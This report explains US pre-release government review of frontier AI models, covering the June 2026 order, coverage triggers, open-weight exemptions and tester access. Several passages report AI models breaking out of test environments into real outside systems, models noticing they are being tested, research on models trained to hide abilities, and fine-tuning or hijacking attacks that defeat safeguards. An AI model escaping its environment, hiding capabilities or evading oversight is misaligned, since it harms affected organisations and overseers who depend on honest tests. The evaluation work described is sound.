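# Government safety review of AI models before release, and the briefing of Congress on them

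## What a pre-release review is and how the US version arose

A pre-release review is an examination of an AI model by someone outside the company developing it, done early enough for the findings to affect whether and how the company releases the model. These reviews cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models before launch, but they also compete on launch dates, a pressure that outside reviewers don't face.

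Drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own planes, as Sanger (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. The United States has no comparable federal requirement for AI models. Since June 2026, the government has instead asked developers of the most capable models to let it examine them before release, under a voluntary framework that officials finished by August and have not published. Over the same months, companies have privately briefed members and staff of Congress on models they had not yet launched. These briefings do not test the models, but they are one way members learn about a model before the public does, and Congress is the body that could make the government's review mandatory.

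### The five parts of a review

Whichever country or agency runs it, a review has five parts:

1. A rule on which models count. It might turn on the computing power that went into training, on measured ability, or on something else.
2. Access. The reviewers need the model itself, for a known length of time and on terms that protect the developer's secrets.
3. Tests, which show what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.
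4. A decision. Someone uses the results to release the model, delay it, restrict who gets it or add protections.
5. A report. The reviewers tell someone what they found, whether that is the developer, other agencies, Congress or the public.

A scheme called a "review" can be strong on one part and nearly empty on another. An agency might test a model for a month but have no say over its release. Its work may still be valuable, because the developer can fix what the testers find, but this is much weaker than drug approval. The American arrangement is similarly uneven. The order behind it names the official who decides which models are covered and outlines the terms of access. The tests are classified, the developer decides whether to release the model, and the order contains little on reporting beyond a provision for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

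Several bodies come up again and again in what follows:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals-intelligence agency, part of what the administration calls the Department of War. Its director decides which models the order covers.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, looks after the defence of civilian federal systems and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.
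- The Commerce Department's testing centre began under President Biden as the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier models.
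- The developers build the models, set the launch dates and, under a voluntary scheme, choose whether to take part at all.

The US testing centre, CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### From Biden's reporting duty to Mythos

The US government began with voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which Biden announced in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write them, told Sanger that the people involved recognised at the time that pledges would not be enough. An executive order followed in October 2023. It placed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to the law firm Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, and created the Commerce Department's testing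 unit. A reporting requirement is less than a review, because a developer can meet it by telling the government about its own work without handing over the model. But the 2023 requirement was compulsory, unlike anything in the present framework.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, but the Commerce unit survived under a new name. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the unit's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to their major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's brief *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements left gaps because they did not provide for telling the public about the testing and did not cover every frontier company.

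One model led the White House to want more than this. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an intruder in. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Mythos set off the government's initial fears. A hospital or a bank can use such a model to find and repair its own flaws, but a criminal can use it to find them first. It therefore matters who gets the model and in what order, and the scheme that followed is largely about that order. Anthropic made its choice alone, and no federal rule would have stopped a less cautious company from releasing the same model to everyone.

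By the end of April, White House officials were describing early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without any power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was working on a different plan, which would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. On May 5, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which partly closed the gap in coverage.

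### The May draft and the June order

Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, attributes the reversal to concerns that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, reportedly raised. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in industry had pushed for 14. The 14-day figure comes from BGR's memo and should be treated with a little caution. The final order's cut from 90 days to 30 is better supported because EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), a summary for universities, also reports it. The summary says industry objected to a long window because it would slow product releases.

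Trump signed the revised order in private on June 2, 2026. Besides the shorter window, BGR found one notable change, the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the revision a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order without changing much of it. In his view, the government would still set the standard for which models count and help choose who gets them early, and companies would still fear that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Judging by the text, he seems right about the structure, but losing two-thirds of the maximum time is a significant change for the people doing the testing.

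The Federal Register published the order on June 5 as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Most of the text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers subjects other than model review. It requires agencies to strengthen their own computer systems, sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury for finding and repairing software flaws, and makes AI-enabled hacking a priority for federal prosecutors. In section 3, which covers the review, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to build two things in consultation with other officials.

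One was a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, which means scoring them on a set of tasks. The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA's director and others.

The other was the voluntary framework, which has three functions. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to select "trusted partners", organisations such as infrastructure operators that receive the model before the public so that they can strengthen their defences. The government therefore gets access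 first, the trusted partners next and the public last. The 30 days come before the partners' access, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), although press accounts often describe them as the 30 days before public release.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so agencies cannot cite the order as grounds for holding a model back. But the order also leaves intact whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. The administration used such authority within two weeks of the signing. In mid-June it imposed export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, and it later told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, SiliconANGLE reported. The framework is voluntary,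 but the government's wider relationship with the companies is not entirely so, and a developer deciding whether to cooperate has good reason to consider what happened to Fable. The Congressional Research Service made a milder version of this point when it suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic's model might affect industry compliance.

### Why "safety review" is too broad a name

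The order's text defines a model as "covered" solely by its cyber capability. A model that gave dangerous help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service places the order within a wider shift from AI safety to AI security. AI safety, which was a concern of Biden's order, includes making models act in line with human values, while AI security is about protection from threats such as cyberattacks.

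Even within cybersecurity, how well a model can break into a computer is a separate question from whether it will do so unasked. In late July Anthropic disclosed that some of its newest models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. A benchmark of hacking skill would have shown that the models were capable of this. By itself, it would not have shown how they behave when what they have been told about their environment is wrong, which is closer to what most people mean by safety.

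The finished framework may be somewhat wider than the order. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to the unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "National security risks" could include biological or chemical weapons, but the same sources said the framework doesn't clearly define that term or "state-of-the-art". How far reviewers look beyond hacking may therefore depend on which officials review the model and what the developer has agreed to.

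### The framework since August

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was now talking to "many more" companies, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported the same confirmation but gave no details of the framework's contents.

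Companies saw the framework the next day at staff-level meetings. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them. Nvidia also sent staff. Officials reportedly encouraged the companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Test results from an early version may not hold for the finished product, but testing later leaves less time to act on bad news. Companies that weren't invited did not see the framework, and three sources said that the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so the White House chose to keep the framework secret, and critics attacked that decision at once.

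Officials had also told AI firms to expect a public event on the framework later in August, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished on September 10. It was not known to have been published by early December.

On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed a separate, public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Unlike the June framework, which is about letting the government examine a model, the accord is mainly about how companies monitor themselves. On the same day Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and on October 4 he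 announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

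The director of CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre, lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on November 10 that would make review compulsory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Review under the June order remains voluntary, so a developer can decline the government's invitation without violating the order.

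## Deciding which models are reviewed

Companies release far more AI models than a government could examine, and most of those models could do little harm. A review scheme therefore needs a rule for choosing which models to examine. Lawmakers and officials have tried three criteria: the amount of computing used to train the model, the size of the company that developed it, and the model's measured ability to do something dangerous. The June order uses measured ability. Most of the state laws and federal bills start with the amount of computing, and several also use company size.

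### Training compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that a developer's computers perform to make a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have decimal places.

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The model works through text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each of them. That makes six in all, so for a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token, the standard estimate is:

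training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and for these, only the parameters used for each token go into the formula. Later stages of training, such as practice on coding problems, add to this total.

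A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, without testing the model. Training on this scale is very expensive, so a high limit excludes universities and small firms. California's SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that limit, but the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

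The New York State Senate's early text of the RAISE Act used the same computing threshold and required that the computing had cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to imitate a stronger one. Without this rule, developers could have used distillation to avoid the threshold, because it can pass on much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, so the final definition may differ from the early one.

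The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ training operations. A general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. Using a compute limit as a default that officials can correct seems sensible.

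In Congress, the main bill with a compute threshold is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, including computing used for later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also set a compute threshold and would have applied it to open-source releases.

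The two bills differ in who could change which models are reviewed. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), a software vendor's guide to the bill, the FRONTIER Act's thresholds could be adjusted by rule. Under the 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Congress would be slow to correct a threshold that may be out of date within a year or two.

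California, New York and the EU use these triggers to assign other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and none of them requires a government test before release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. The definitions still matter for pre-release review because Congress would probably borrow from them if it made such review compulsory.

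### The developer's size

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. Dean Ball later joined the White House's science office, but the paper does not represent the government's position.

Choosing models for review by the size of the company has considerable advantages. Auditors can check revenue and spending from a company's accounts, but would have to take its word for much of the training compute. A size test also keeps working when a company finds a cheaper way to train. And some of the risk comes from how a company behaves, including how well it guards its model files and what it allows unreleased models to do. A rule about individual models may never cover that behavior.

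The FRONTIER Act combines size with compute. Its "large" tier covers frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. For the "very large" tier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, according to the bill text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on AI but had almost no revenue would fall outside the large tier, even though it could still build a very capable model.

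A more basic limitation of using company size to trigger review is that it identifies companies rather than models. A large company may release dozens of minor models in a year, so reviewers would still need another way to decide which ones to test.

### Measured capability and the NSA's decision

A trigger based on a model's capabilities directly measures what officials want to know, such as whether the model could break into a power company's network. Compute and company size are only proxies for this.

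Under the June order, a developer asks whether its unfinished model qualifies, officials score the model on the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and the president's assistant for science and technology, along with others from the Department of War where appropriate.

NIST is not on that list, although the order gives it a consultative role in building the benchmark. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation And Risk* (2026) notes that NIST has traditionally handled AI benchmarks and standards. Its testing centre also already had agreements with the main developers, so leaving it off the list is odd.

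The order is also unclear about what the NSA's director decides. The White House text tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" for covered models, and its next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. Taken literally, "such a determination" means setting the threshold. K&L Gates and Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) took it to mean the decision on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that one official would set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The article proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money. That would take more time and staff, but it would give the NSA a second opinion from people with security clearances.

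Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, has a different complaint. He wrote that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but "can't decline the label", which the NSA applies using a benchmark that the developer cannot see or contest. Breaking Defense (2026), which reported his remarks, noted that the developer may not even learn its model's score. By its own terms, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, which supports Koopman's point about contesting the result.

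He may be overstating the NSA's reach before a launch. The agency cannot score a model that it does not have. If a developer keeps an unreleased model to itself, the label will probably arrive after release, too late for the 30-day window to serve its purpose. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on August 27 that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one. Defense One cautioned that "access" could mean using a model through a company's ordinary service.

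In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review, the clearest public sign of the process at work. CBS News noted that neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose that a review took place.

### What is public about the threshold

The benchmark's tasks and the score a model must reach are secret. The known details of the August framework come from unnamed sources. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking. People familiar with the framework expected it to cover the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought it might not cover those from Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. They also warned that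 developers and the White House could disagree about which models qualify because the wording is loose. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the questions that secrecy had left open.

"State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, while the order's word "threshold" suggests a fixed score. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced models, and calls this a moving benchmark. Under a relative standard, a model as good at hacking as Mythos was in April 2026 would stop qualifying for review once enough rivals had overtaken it, even if the hospital networks it could break into were no better defended. A fixed score avoids that problem, but more models would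 reach it as the technology improved, and the reviewers would need either more staff or a higher score.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for adversaries to work out which attacks the government knows how to detect, as Hickok (2026) acknowledged in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. It also makes it harder for developers to train their models to do badly on the tasks. But Hickok objects that smaller companies and academic researchers have no way to know what the threshold is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it. A start-up without cleared staff might not know that it had built a covered model.

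Export-control law offers a way to deal with both concerns. For decades the government has published simple technical limits for sensitive products, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. De Mooy (2026) proposed the same arrangement for AI in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Developers could use a public screen based on computing or capability to learn whether to expect a review, while the detailed tests would stay secret. The government would probably lose little by this, because the screen would not reveal how the tests work and could change as models improved.

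### The exemption for open-weight models

At the White House meeting on August 4, officials told companies that the framework would not cover open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported for Politico that the review would focus on top-tier American products and exempt a growing class of lower-cost software, which three unnamed sources specified as open-source and open-weight models. The exemption therefore seems to depend on whether a model is open, not on its price. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt from the testing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

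One argument for the exemption is that open models are not yet dangerous enough to need review. In June, R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) placed the cheap open-weight models below the order's threshold "for now". It quoted Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the start-up Tzafon, who said that a small model could not yet find security flaws on its own. The administration also has an industrial motive. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world. A month's wait would not help with that. A voluntary American scheme was also unlikely to persuade Chinese developers to submit unreleased models.

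The first argument doesn't really support an exemption, though. Open models that score below the benchmark's threshold wouldn't be reviewed anyway. The exemption matters only once an open model scores above it, which is when review before release would be most valuable, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Accounts differ on how close open models are to that point. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote that they do not yet match the top American systems, while The Straits Times described a wave of Chinese open models that rival them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory review of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models and would gain from burdens on its open competitors, but that interest doesn't change the point about downloaded weights.

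### Three invented models under each trigger

Suppose three models, each made by an American company, are equally good at hacking, close to the best in the world.

- The large closed model has 1 trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The computing cost several hundred million dollars. Its developer has $8 billion in revenue and spends $12 billion a year on AI.
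- The cheap closed model has 60 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, or 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its developer, a start-up with $30 million in revenue, then trained it intensively on hacking exercises, which still left the total below 10²⁵.
- The modified open model began as the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model from the earlier calculation. A company as large as the first developer published its weights. A small start-up downloaded them and spent 10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of the original amount, fine-tuning the model for hacking.

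| Trigger | Large closed model | Cheap closed model | Modified open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order, text alone | Covered, if its score is high enough | Covered, if its score is high enough | Covered, if its score is high enough |
| August framework, as reported | Covered | Covered, if officials call it state-of-the-art | Exempt |
| California SB 53 | Covered, with the heavier duties | Not covered | Original developer covered; start-up probably not |
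| New York RAISE Act, early text | Covered | Not covered, unless distilled from a frontier model | Original developer covered; start-up probably not |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Not covered, unless the Commission designates it | Original developer covered; start-up not |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered, in the top tier | Not covered | Original developer covered; start-up below the size tiers |
| American AI Security Act | Depends on Commerce's rules | Depends on Commerce's rules | Depends on Commerce's rules |

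Every review trigger with a settled definition applies to the large closed model. The cheap model is just as good at hacking, but it falls below all the compute limits.

Under California's law, the modified model is still a frontier model, because the definition counts the computing from the original training run. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet that definition, and the start-up used hardly any. The law therefore probably covers the model but not the company that made it more dangerous. The EU has a similar gap. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be 4 × 10²⁵ operations, 400 times what the start-up used.

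The last row of the table is uncertain because, according to MeriTalk, Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would have the Commerce Department define covered models by regulation. Officials could then keep the definition up to date, but nobody can yet tell how many models the bill would cover.

### What slips past the triggers

Dangerous models that fall below a fixed compute limit are likely to become more common. Better data and training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a limit that catches every dangerous model today will miss some later. Developers can also raise a model's performance after training by letting it work longer on each problem, and that computing doesn't count towards the limit. As budgets grow, a limit of 10²⁶ operations will also catch more harmless models.

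A capability trigger avoids this but is somewhat circular, because nobody knows a model qualifies until somebody tests it. The US procedure relies on the developer to come forward, but a company that set out to build a coding assistant may not realise how good its model is at breaking into systems. The triggers are best used in sequence, with compute and a few quick public tests determining which models go on to the full benchmark. De Mooy's public screen would work this way.

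The June order also has no step for reviewing a model again if its developer retrains it after release. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after a "substantial modification". Developers update their models often, so a low threshold for "substantial" would swamp the NSA with repeat reviews.

Models that a company uses only internally may be the most serious omission. The order's 30-day period ends at a planned release, so it never starts for a model with no planned release. Yet such models can already do damage. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment that month and broke into several outside systems, including the AI software platform Hugging Face. One of the two models the agent used was an unreleased internal prototype, so a review timed to its release would have come too late.

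Some of the other laws and bills do cover developers' internal work with their models. California requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department designate models by capability. Developers of those models would have to report any attempt by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, regardless of its launch date.

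*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which a company lets its AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. A company could do this with a model it never intended to sell.

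## Giving reviewers access before release

Once officials decide that a model is covered, its developer can let them examine it. What they learn depends on how long they have, which version of the model they get and what else the developer shows them. The June order limits the time and leaves most of the rest to negotiation.

### When the 30 days begin and end

Under the White House text, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...", with no mention of the public. The word "other" suggests that the government is the first trusted partner.

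Press accounts tend to omit the partners, who receive a model after the government but before the public. CBS News described the order as asking companies to share models "before they are released to the public", and De Mooy wrote of access for up to thirty days "before release". Neither description is strictly false, but readers could easily conclude that a model reaches the public a month after the government gets it. The Brennan Center described the sequence correctly. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says that accounts describing the release as public are mistaken, unless the press is using "public" in an unusual sense.

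An example timeline shows the difference. Suppose a developer asks in mid-February 2027 whether its new model is covered, the NSA takes two weeks to decide, and the government then uses its full 30 days. Suppose also that the trusted partners have exclusive access to the model for three weeks. That figure is an assumption, because the order doesn't specify one.

| Date in 2027 | The order's text | The press version |
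|---|---|---|
| February 15 | Developer asks whether the model is covered | Same |
| March 1 | NSA designates the model; government access begins | Same |
| March 31 | Trusted partners get the model | The public gets the model |
| April 21 | The public gets the model | The model has been public for three weeks |

Under the order's wording, the government first gets access to the model 51 days before public release, compared with 30 days in the press version. The press version is also worse for the partners. A hospital network that received the model on March 31 would have no head start over criminals, and one that received it earlier would have access during the month meant for the government.

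The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave officials one week would still comply with the order. They also seem to apply only to models that the NSA has already designated, so the time spent on scoring would be additional. Just Security notes that the order leaves open whether the government loses its access when the period ends, and that a developer and the government could in theory leave a model with the partners indefinitely.

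OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gives some idea of how long a partners-only stage might last, although it came out before officials had finished the framework. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman said the company had planned to launch it publicly that day. The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had cleared a broad release, so the public waited at least 12 days.

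### What each level of access can show

The order doesn't specify whether "access" means an ordinary customer account or a copy of the model itself. The difference matters most when testers find nothing. If testers with an ordinary account get a model to write working attack code, they have shown that it can, and deeper access wouldn't change that. If they fail, the model may be harmless, or they may have lacked the right tools.

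At the shallowest level of access, which researchers call black-box access, testers can only send queries to the finished product and see its outputs. This is a fair test of what an outsider could do with the product on launch day, including how well the safeguards hold. It is a poor test of the model's abilities because it is hard to tell whether a model that doesn't write an exploit is refusing or unable to.

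Testing a version with the safeguards off largely removes that ambiguity. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has had little or no training to refuse, and switch off the filters that normally screen its answers. Testers need this version even if the public will never see it, because people regularly find ways around safeguards and anyone who stole the model could remove them. But testing this version doesn't show how well the released product is protected, so a thorough review needs both.

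Many frontier models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. The full text helps a tester work out why a model failed. If the model planned an attack correctly but failed because a tool was badly configured, its score understates its ability. The reasoning can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found when it read some of GPT-5's reasoning in 2025. The written reasoning isn't a complete record of how the model reached its answer, so a transcript with no signs of a problem is only modest reassurance.

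Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model can look for abilities that prompting misses. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password, and a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability. The experiment shows that a low score from prompting alone can be wrong, and that a modest amount of training can expose the error. It doesn't show that commercial models hide abilities, because the researchers trained these models to do so.

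Letting reviewers fine-tune the model also matters if the developer plans to sell fine-tuning as a service. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. Testers who had only queried the original model would have missed this.

Testers have the deepest technical access when they have the model's weights. They can then examine its internal calculations, search systematically for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see their questions. But anyone who stole the weights from the testers would have the whole model.

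Documents are probably the most underrated kind of access. Training data records can show whether the model was trained on the test questions. Outsiders can use the developer's own test results to decide where to look first, and the version history to check whether they have the model that will ship. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that serious audits need this material as well as access to the model's inner workings.

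Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguished between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. They argued that expanding access reduces false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability, but raises security problems and demands more of the evaluators. They proposed three standard levels, from queries with minimal information to full access with comprehensive information. If a review's report stated its level, readers could judge much better how far to trust a finding of "no serious risk". The government's reviews have no publicly stated level.

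### The agreements already in force

Before the order, the Commerce Department's centre already had memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from August 2024. They provided for access to new models and joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so neither company would break the law by withholding a model.

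The centre, by then called CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It had already renegotiated its two older agreements to match the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson described the older agreements as ongoing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The changes to the text aren't public.

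NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the best public account of the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

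The announcement doesn't give a minimum testing period or mention fine-tuning, weights or internal documents, all of which would matter to anyone relying on the results. The word "frequently" implies that some models arrived with their safeguards intact, but outsiders can't tell which. But the announcement sets no 30-day limit, so a developer could apparently give CAISI access months before launch and still offer the order's 30 days later, although how the two routes fit together is unclear.

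In late June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer outside CAISI's testing, according to Herald Business, which cited a New York Times report that officials were pressing the company to sign an agreement. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) also reported that the White House had asked Meta to sign. The basic weakness of access by agreement is that developers are free to decline, as Meta was.

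Britain's arrangements are voluntary too. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden write in a client memo, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, that the government's role in testing is more institutionalised there than in the American framework. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two governments.

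The two institutes have since worked together on products from OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST (2025) credits that work with concrete security improvements. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attack that combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. For tests of its biological safeguards, the company gave UK AISI helpful-only models and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors.

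Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concluded that fuller access made the testers more effective. Both companies had an interest in making the partnership look good, but publishing their own flaws is fairly good evidence that the testers found something.

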